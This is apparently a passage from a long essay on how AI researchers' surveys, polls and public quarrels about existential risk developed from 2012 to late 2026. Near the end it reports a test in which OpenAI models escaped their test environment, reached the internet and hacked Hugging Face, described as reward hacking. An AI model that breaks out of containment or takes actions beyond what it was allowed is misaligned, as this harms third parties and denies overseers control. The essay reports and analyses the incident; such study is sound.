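The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013 and published a short version of the results in 2014. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and avoided words such as "singularity" that might put people off. Assuming that science continued without major disruption, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that such a machine would exist. They then had to assume that it would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

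| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

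The combined figures depend heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. Of the 170 answers, 115 came from people at conferences the two had organised or hosted, and these respondents knew them. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of about 7 per cent, less than half the overall figure. That is still high for such an outcome, and the most-cited authors gave another 13 per cent to an outcome that was bad "on balance".

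The same authors doubted a fast takeoff. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 50 per cent chance within 30 years.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who found the subject confused would not reply to their survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to take part, called the questionnaire biased and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided". To find out what such people thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to answer. Three replied. Two of them belonged to the survey's group of most-cited authors, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom rightly drew no firm conclusion from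 so few replies, and the three may not have resembled the other 25.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. He criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, and ran his own poll of AAAI fellows, senior researchers whom the society honours for their achievements. He asked them when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni considered that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat. He also quoted an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

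Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked for a date rather than about a threat, and a distant date does not mean there is no risk. They pointed out that most experts also expect the worst of climate change to be decades away. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known worried researchers as evidence that researchers were not worried. Bostrom would probably have given the same answer, since he had written that the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early.

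Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Etzioni had also repeated a complaint that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity.

The two polls' answers are compatible. A researcher who gives the median answers of Bostrom's most-cited authors sees a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and after that an even chance of superintelligence within another 30 years. If Etzioni asks her in 2016 when superintelligence will arrive, she will choose "more than 25 years", because 25 years from then is only 2041. She can still think there is an 8 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, so it is hard to tell how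 worried someone is from their predicted date alone.

Dafoe and Russell made a strong case against the headline, but they also presented Bostrom's numbers in the way that best supported their argument. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of the 100 authors had replied, so that could be as few as 15 people. Respondents also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance of existing, and a 20 per cent chance of turning out badly if it does, puts the overall chance of a bad outcome at 10 per cent.

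Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email and that Bostrom had accepted. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also said his article had offered "unique data" on the risk of AI, but did not reply to the objection that his poll had no question about risk.

### What researchers thought the worried had misunderstood

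AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group concerned about existential risk, began a series of larger surveys in 2016, led by Katja Grace. She invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, which avoided the problem of surveying guests at one's own meetings. Her definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than Bostrom's because it required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2061, and gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

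Some respondents also had a chance to criticise people like Grace. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, reports their answers to two questions:

- How far do "misunderstandings of AI research" explain people's worries about future risks? She received 118 answers, on a five-point scale, and most respondents thought the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings.
- "What do you think are the most important misunderstandings, if there are any?" This time 74 people wrote an explanation.

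Grace thought that many of the explanations expressed the same view, that the impressive examples of AI were a large fraction of everything it could do, that it often failed at slight variations on them, and that nobody knew how to build a system that could live successfully even as a rat. LeCun had also used a rat as his example a year or two earlier. Grace accepted that the researchers probably knew more than she did about the state of AI, and tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought.

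Grace also suspected that AI researchers had misjudged the disagreement. She guessed that they often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive, so when they meet someone who is worried, they suppose that this person expects dangerous AI soon. She called this a "weak impression", but LeCun's argument with Muehlhauser, in which both expected a long wait, is a good example.

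The question was too broad to show whose concerns the researchers had in mind. Grace acknowledged that it covered both Russell's argument about incomplete objectives and reporters' fears of killer sex robots. A respondent who had just seen a chatbot story illustrated with a Terminator picture could attribute the concerns to misunderstandings and still give extinction a 5 per cent chance.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences, some of whom had also answered in 2016. The respondents' median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was lower, at 2 per cent.

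### From interviews to a list of objections

Interviews can show how researchers arrived at their views, which survey percentages do not. In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. The timing was useful because the interviews preceded ChatGPT's release that November. Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred material written by other machine learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This supports the decision by Amodei and his co-authors in 2016 to write about cleaning robots instead of superintelligence.

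Field (2025) used 42 of Gates's interviews to design the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He had a language model pick out the main objections and turned the most common ones into nine statements. He then emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics. About one in ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded Field's work.

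| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
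| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

Field's abstract reports that 78 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed both with this and that people overstate the risks, so the figure is not a clear victory for the advocates. The two views are consistent, since someone can think that engineers ought to worry about catastrophe as part of their job and also that newspapers exaggerate it.

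Many respondents did not know the advocates' vocabulary. Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the other respondents about standard machine learning concepts, especially the harder ones.

Field identified two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, similar to the positions Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had debated in 2012. People with the tool outlook tended to know less about safety research. For example, 41 per cent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the concept. Field suggested that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it.

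Field's data only weakly support this explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The correlation may also arise because worried people read more about safety. Field tested the effect of reading more directly by randomly assigning respondents one of four short passages, including one by Russell and a news story that did not mention AGI. Russell's passage got the best reception, but none of the passages changed opinions enough for Field to be sure of an effect. Five minutes of reading is not much, but if respondents had simply lacked information, their opinions should have been easier to change.

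### Who answers the email

In 2023, AI Impacts widened its survey to six conferences and journals, and received 2,778 answers from about 20,000 invitations (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One version of the main question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to this version was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high estimates.

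About 85 per cent of the people invited did not answer. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a post about the results, drew the objection that many researchers who are not concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent on nearly the same question before the talk began.

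In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace answered the objection that researchers concerned about AI were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so unconcerned researchers had little reason to stay away. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest in the topic. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not make skeptics quit.

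Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought only a little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent, so enthusiasts did not produce the result. But some of these people chose an option that included the words "I can't remember thinking about this", so a skeptic could object that the headline figure partly reflects the first guesses of people who had never considered the question.

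Non-response can also hide a skew toward technological optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the predicted dates too early.

A survey's definition of an expert matters as much as its response rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) required its 272 experts, some of whom nominated themselves, to have substantial knowledge or experience related to the harms of AI. This requirement is sensible for ranking harms, but it leaves out most people who build AI systems and think the harms are minor. The fellows Etzioni surveyed, by contrast, qualified through long achievement in AI and did not need any knowledge of risk.

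### One worry or a probability

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argued that AI Impacts was wrong to ask researchers for the probability of extinction, because the question treats them as people with special access to the future and leaves no room for other concerns. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

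Only 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues saw this as a correction to the attention extinction receives in the media and politics. However, they counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" separately. Together with existential risk, these still make up a small minority of at most about 10 per cent, and possibly less, because one answer could fall into several categories.

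They also compared the researchers with the British public, using official polls from 2023. The two groups differed mostly about AI's benefits. Researchers were far more positive about AI, and 87 per cent thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Both groups chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

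The 3 per cent and AI Impacts' 5 per cent measure different things, much like the two polls of 2016. O'Donovan and colleagues' open question allows only one answer, so a researcher who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI ends human civilisation may still write "fake news", because she sees it every day. AI Impacts' question requires every respondent to give a number for a danger that many of them would not have mentioned unprompted. The open question is the better guide to whether researchers are preoccupied with extinction, and it suggests that very few are.

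AI Impacts in turn criticised the rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for its response rate, which was only 4 per cent. They had reported 7.6 per cent because they counted everyone who started the survey, including people who gave up or did not tick the consent box. The survey also found that the researchers who agreed that AGI is inevitable, about half of the total, were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment: 5 per cent did, against 1 per cent of those who disagreed.

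### The results published in September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Like Etzioni in his headline ten years earlier, Coxon was speaking for the experts, but he said they were afraid.

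In the same month, AI Impacts published the results of its fourth survey, conducted in December 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment had doubled in a year, from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent at least 25 per cent. The fullest press account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

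Respondents also came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. The median year by which they gave it an even chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Researchers became more worried as their timelines shortened, which fits the skeptics' earlier argument that AI was too far off to worry about, but the surveys can't establish that one change caused the other.

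Respondents were split on which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing faster than the current pace, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the same. Support for more safety research was much broader, at 72 per cent. More respondents were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83 per cent) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent), which fits O'Donovan's result.

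The figures only partly support Coxon. Researchers put the danger well above zero, but the median respondent did not expect a 50% chance of even high-level machine intelligence until 2042, long after the end of the decade. However, Coxon was talking about people at the leading companies, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few of them, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it recruits from. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

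Interviews can include some of the people missing from surveys but can't show how many of them there are. Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned about AI risk, released filmed conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of the companies, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented among them.

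Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. By contrast, the 25 members of the 2009 AAAI panel had mostly doubted an intelligence explosion. However, neither group was a random sample, and Krueger had been arguing for the risk since his student days. The interviewees also disagreed about what would happen once AI systems could do AI research on their own.

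### What the surveys can measure

Grace defends her surveys mainly by arguing that they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Low response rates do not weaken her point much. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2023 invitation thought the risk was zero, the survey would still have found more than a thousand published AI researchers who put it at 5 per cent or higher. The surveys also refute the claim that the experts expect doom, since 68 per cent of the 2023 respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

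Surveys are much worse at measuring the risk itself than at measuring what researchers believe. People can check a weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain by counting how often it rains on such days, but there is no similar record for human extinction. The answers also change with the wording of the question. In 2024 researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks.

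The wording may affect estimates of extinction even more. In an experiment that Grace discusses, some people saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who means 0.0001 per cent would probably enter 0 or 1, not 5. Her reply is reasonable, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a survey's 5 or 10 per cent as a measured probability in an expected-value calculation.

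AI Impacts' question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace says that she does not know how much of the answer refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. A headline giving a 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill us all" therefore overstates the result.

Grace argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are better than those of whoever is in charge. This is a good argument for investigating the danger, but it does not help anyone find out whether Bostrom was right. Two researchers who both answer 5 per cent may doubt different premises. One may think machines will never reach human level, while the other expects them to within ten years and trusts engineers to keep them under control.

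## After 2017: what the split left to later debates

People who argue about AI in 2026 still disagree about whether to focus on future or present dangers and about who counts as an expert, and they still suspect each other's motives. All of this was familiar in 2015, but the later disputes are only partly a continuation of the first. Many of the people now making these arguments took no part in the original quarrel, and some of those who did have changed sides.

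### Present harms against future ones

In June 2016, the same month Amodei and colleagues published their list of safety problems, the risk advocates met a new kind of critic. Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who studied the social effects of technology, complained in a New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that warnings by Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" and argued that developers were already building sexism and racism into programs that classify people at work, at home and in the courts. For example, a program that learns from a company's past hiring decisions will prefer men if the company did.

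Crawford also attacked the advocates themselves. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and that perhaps the biggest threat to them was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She added that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias.

Selman, Dietterich and Horvitz had also put nearer-term problems first in 2015, but they were defending their field, whereas Crawford was criticising both the people who built AI and the people who feared it.

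AI ethics, the field that grew up around such concerns, has different origins from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Ethics researchers would surely have studied biased software even if nobody had written *Superintelligence*, but the quarrel of 2014 gave them an opponent and a ready-made way of ranking problems.

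The two fields clashed openly in 2023. That March, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Many who worked on AI policy objected strongly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists each camp's complaints about the other and warns that both camps are partly stereotypes. Ethics researchers complained that safety researchers belittled their work, that companies had fired people for raising concerns about present harms and then invested heavily in alignment, and that talk of extinction was starting to dominate discussions with governments. Safety researchers complained that critics called their concerns a fetish or a religion instead of answering them, and dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect".

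Safety researchers' manner made things worse. According to anecdotes in the same paper, they went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI, which left those people feeling interrogated.

The paper identifies one main factual disagreement behind the insults. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Disputes about money and urgency mostly follow from that disagreement. Bostrom and his critics disagreed about the same thing, so in this respect the later quarrel inherited its central question. But many people fit neither stereotype. Someone can believe both that AI may escape control and that companies profit from talking about that risk.

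In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply from the following year, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Bengio, who by then was worried about both kinds of harm, answered the distraction argument in a Q&A on his website. He asked whether people should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. He also thought the publicity about extinction was speeding up regulation, and so was doing more to counter current harms than any earlier campaign had.

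### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Crawford and Bengio made opposite claims about something roughly measurable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", because web searches about AI ethics held steady or increased while extinction was in the news, and ethics organisations continued to receive money. This is weak evidence because interest in AI as a whole was growing, so ethics groups may have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the competition.

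An experiment can separate the two effects better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

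The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but did not consistently make them less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People were consistently more worried about these present harms than about catastrophe. In the second study, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third study found no such drop.

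Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His experiment is good evidence about newspaper readers, and it makes the claim about public concern look wrong. But Crawford had also written about money and conferences, and readers can worry about two problems at once more easily than a foundation can fund both from a limited budget. The experiment used five headlines in an online survey, which cannot show how a foundation or a parliament divides its time and budget, so the claim about resources remains mostly untested.

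Hoes announced the result online by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the finding but called that phrase "beyond obnoxious". The vocabulary, at least, had lasted since January 2015, when Littman also referred to science fiction.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers now mostly ignore each other's work. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score nearly all of them on how far they discussed the other field and how far they combined its concerns with their own. They classified 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mentioned the other field politely but kept their work separate, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 were openly confrontational. Ethics papers were more likely to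 be confrontational, and safety papers were more likely to take the other two approaches.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they give their lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field. A paper on measuring errors in face recognition gets that score, even though readers wouldn't expect it to discuss extinction. The figure may therefore reflect ordinary specialisation more than hostility. Fewer than one paper in a hundred was openly confrontational, so most of the open conflict must have taken place in newspapers and on social media.

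Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field, and that 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. Yet they also classified 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because keywords from both fields appeared in their work. Shared keywords do not prove shared interests, but such a large share of mixed authors suggests that the two camps are less divided than is often supposed.

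They also describe how engineers complain that they can't tell from ethics researchers' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model. Ng had made much the same complaint about safety research.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Researchers who had discounted Russell's warnings because he did not come from deep learning could no longer use that argument after May 2023, when Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, he and Bengio joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. As Hoes and Gilardi quote it, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

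LeCun did not sign, although he, Hinton and Bengio had all signed FLI's milder letter of 2015. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning.

Bengio explained his change of mind by answering imaginary questioners. One says that nobody knows what superhuman AI will look like, so trying to make it safe is like writing rules for airliners before the Wright brothers had flown. This is close to Ng's objection of 2015. Bengio answered, "I used to think exactly like this." He had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he expected it in 5 to 20. Language models had become competent much faster than he expected, mainly because companies made them bigger, and they gave researchers a good idea of what was still missing.

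Hinton argues, and Bengio repeats, that machines can share knowledge much faster than people can. Many copies of one network can each read a different part of the internet and then combine what they have learned by exchanging the strengths of their connections. People have to use words, which carry only a few bits a second. Even at ten bits a second, a person would need about 50,000 years to transmit the connection strengths of a network with a trillion connections, each stored as a 16-bit number. So a machine could know far more than any human even if it learned less efficiently from each example, though this is no reason to think it would use the knowledge badly.

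Bengio relied for this on arguments that the advocates had made years earlier, including instrumental convergence. He was confident that people could build a superhuman system that only answered questions and had no goals, but pointed out that somebody could easily write a program around it that acted on the answers. Programmers had already done this with ChatGPT, using a tool called Auto-GPT. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had argued over the same possibility in 2012, when nobody had such a system to test.

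Bengio also proposed a poll that makes people divide their opinion into four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a goal with catastrophic consequences.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even then, existing defences will protect humanity.

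The approximate risk is A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D). The middle part is the chance that B or C happens, if the two are independent. Here are two invented respondents:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 60% |
| D | 95% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe | about 0.4% | about 24% |

Like Bostrom's premises, the poll shows where two people disagree. It also adds B, the person with bad intentions. Bostrom's central argument did not depend on such a person. LeCun's point that machines have no instinct to dominate does not address B, because a human supplies the goal.

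A working machine changed Bengio's forecast, just as progress in machine vision had changed Selman's. His reasons for fearing such machines came largely from the advocates, and he had heard many of those reasons from Krueger ten years before. The arguments apparently did not move him while the machines seemed far away.

LeCun was unimpressed by the same machines. In a talk at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that large language models were very limited and "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). They learn mainly to predict the next word. He thinks machines need to build an internal model of the physical world and predict what will happen in it, and he had said much the same in 2015. JEPA is his attempt to design such a machine.

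If LeCun is right, a larger ChatGPT will not become superintelligent. But he hopes his own approach will lead to systems that understand the world and anticipate events. Such a system sounds more like Omohundro's planning agent than a chatbot does, so LeCun's doubts about language models are not evidence that their successors will be safe. He still needs his older argument about instincts and design to support that claim.

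Since 2023 nobody has been able to settle the question by citing the three pioneers of deep learning, because two of them disagree with the third. People still demanded credentials, but some critics turned the complaint around. In 2015 it had been that philosophers and physicists were talking about a technical subject. The *Nature* editorial quotes Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, who objected that letters by industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert" and that technologists were leaving everyone else out.

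Michael Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley, repeated the original complaint when he talked to the French newspaper *Libération* about staff resigning from AI companies. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he describes them as naive 25-year-olds, many with a background in philosophy or the humanities, who do no engineering and meet to discuss "grand science-fiction ideas". That may be fair to some of them, but it does not fit Hinton or Bengio.

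### From selling fear to selling AI

In 2015 people who suspected the advocates' motives thought that fear sold books and brought in donations, but by 2023 critics were saying that it helped sell AI. The *Nature* editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* adds that talk of extinction helps companies recruit, because it makes their work sound important.

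This charge was largely new. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, Brustein (2023) compared FLI's 2015 documents with its 2023 letter and found that the earlier ones never mention the risk of self-interested technology companies dominating the field. Anthony Aguirre, who attended the Puerto Rico conference and helped draft the later letter, told him, "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another." This was a slight exaggeration, because Google had bought DeepMind a year before the conference. But a laboratory that sold nothing had little to gain from a reputation for dangerous power, whereas by 2023 several companies had chatbots to sell and could benefit from one.

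The advocates usually reply that the concern is older than the companies. In 1965 Good wrote about keeping an ultraintelligent machine under control, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and Omohundro described his AI drives in 2008. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. These companies therefore can't have invented the fear to promote their products, but they may find it useful now, and an academic who sincerely believes in the danger may help them without meaning to. Some ethics researchers want the advocates to admit this whether or not the danger is real. Admitting it would do little to weaken the advocates' case, because a claim can be true even if companies profit from it.

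The charge also has two versions, which make different predictions. If doom talk weakens the case for regulation, as *Nature* argued, companies that encourage it should end up with fewer rules. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports the view of other skeptics, who expect doom talk to produce rules that large companies can afford to follow and small competitors cannot. An executive could hope for either outcome, but anyone making the accusation should say which one they mean, because evidence for the first would count against the second.

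LeCun's third theory is about vanity. At Sciences Po he said that Amodei and others who warn of extinction partly want to wrap themselves in ethics, and that they have an enormous superiority complex. He pointed to Open Philanthropy's role in financing Anthropic and to its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through donations and careers. The history gives him some support. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy before he ran a company, and Legg was worried about AI when he helped found DeepMind. In such cases the fear came before the company, which fits badly with the theory that companies spread fear as advertising. This history may embarrass the advocates more than that theory does, because some of the people who were most afraid of the technology went on to build it.

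LeCun also has a stake in the debate, because he now heads AMI Labs, a company whose approach competes with the language models he calls a dead end.

LeCun thinks that executives who warn about AI are putting on a show, but Hinton thinks that some of them mean it. In a *Guardian* interview reported in 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), Hinton said that Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understand the risks but do not care about them and want the money. Jordan doubts the motives of the employees who resign. He said they like to feel virtuous and important, and claim to give up money when they already have their stock options.

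None of these theories has predicted behavior very well. Yampolskiy's comparison with tobacco companies implied that people who earn their living from AI would deny that it was dangerous, but by 2026 many of them were publicly saying that it was dangerous.

### The letter of July 2026

In the 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, except that he described a single machine rather than companies. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, the employees asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let everyone slow down together.

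The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names some of the senior people who signed. They include Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, their Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In 2015 the people who asked for caution mostly worked outside the companies making the fastest progress, but now they included the leaders of some such companies.

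The drafting drew partly on FLI's first letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi, a strong supporter, admired the employees' letter for asking only for the means to slow down, using "pacing" instead of "pause", and not spelling out the existential threats. This allowed people to sign without agreeing about the danger. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

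The signatories of 2015 wanted more research, whereas these signatories wanted a way to slow down their own work. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, and Altman said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

An accident had just made the danger easier to imagine. While OpenAI was testing two models on their ability to exploit software weaknesses, the models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI initially said the models were extremely focused on solving the test and had concluded that Hugging Face might have the solutions. This behavior looks like the reward hacking on the 2016 list, and like Russell's coffee robot.

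董 reports in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blamed the summer's attacks on weak containment, not on any inner drive toward autonomy. His explanation and the advocates' can both be correct, since the advocates never claimed that a machine needed such a drive. The tests were unusual, though, because OpenAI had made at least one of the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The break-in is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary product would do the same. It is better evidence on LeCun's old point about cars without brakes, because competent engineers wrongly thought they had fitted the brakes.

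### Where the line runs in late 2026

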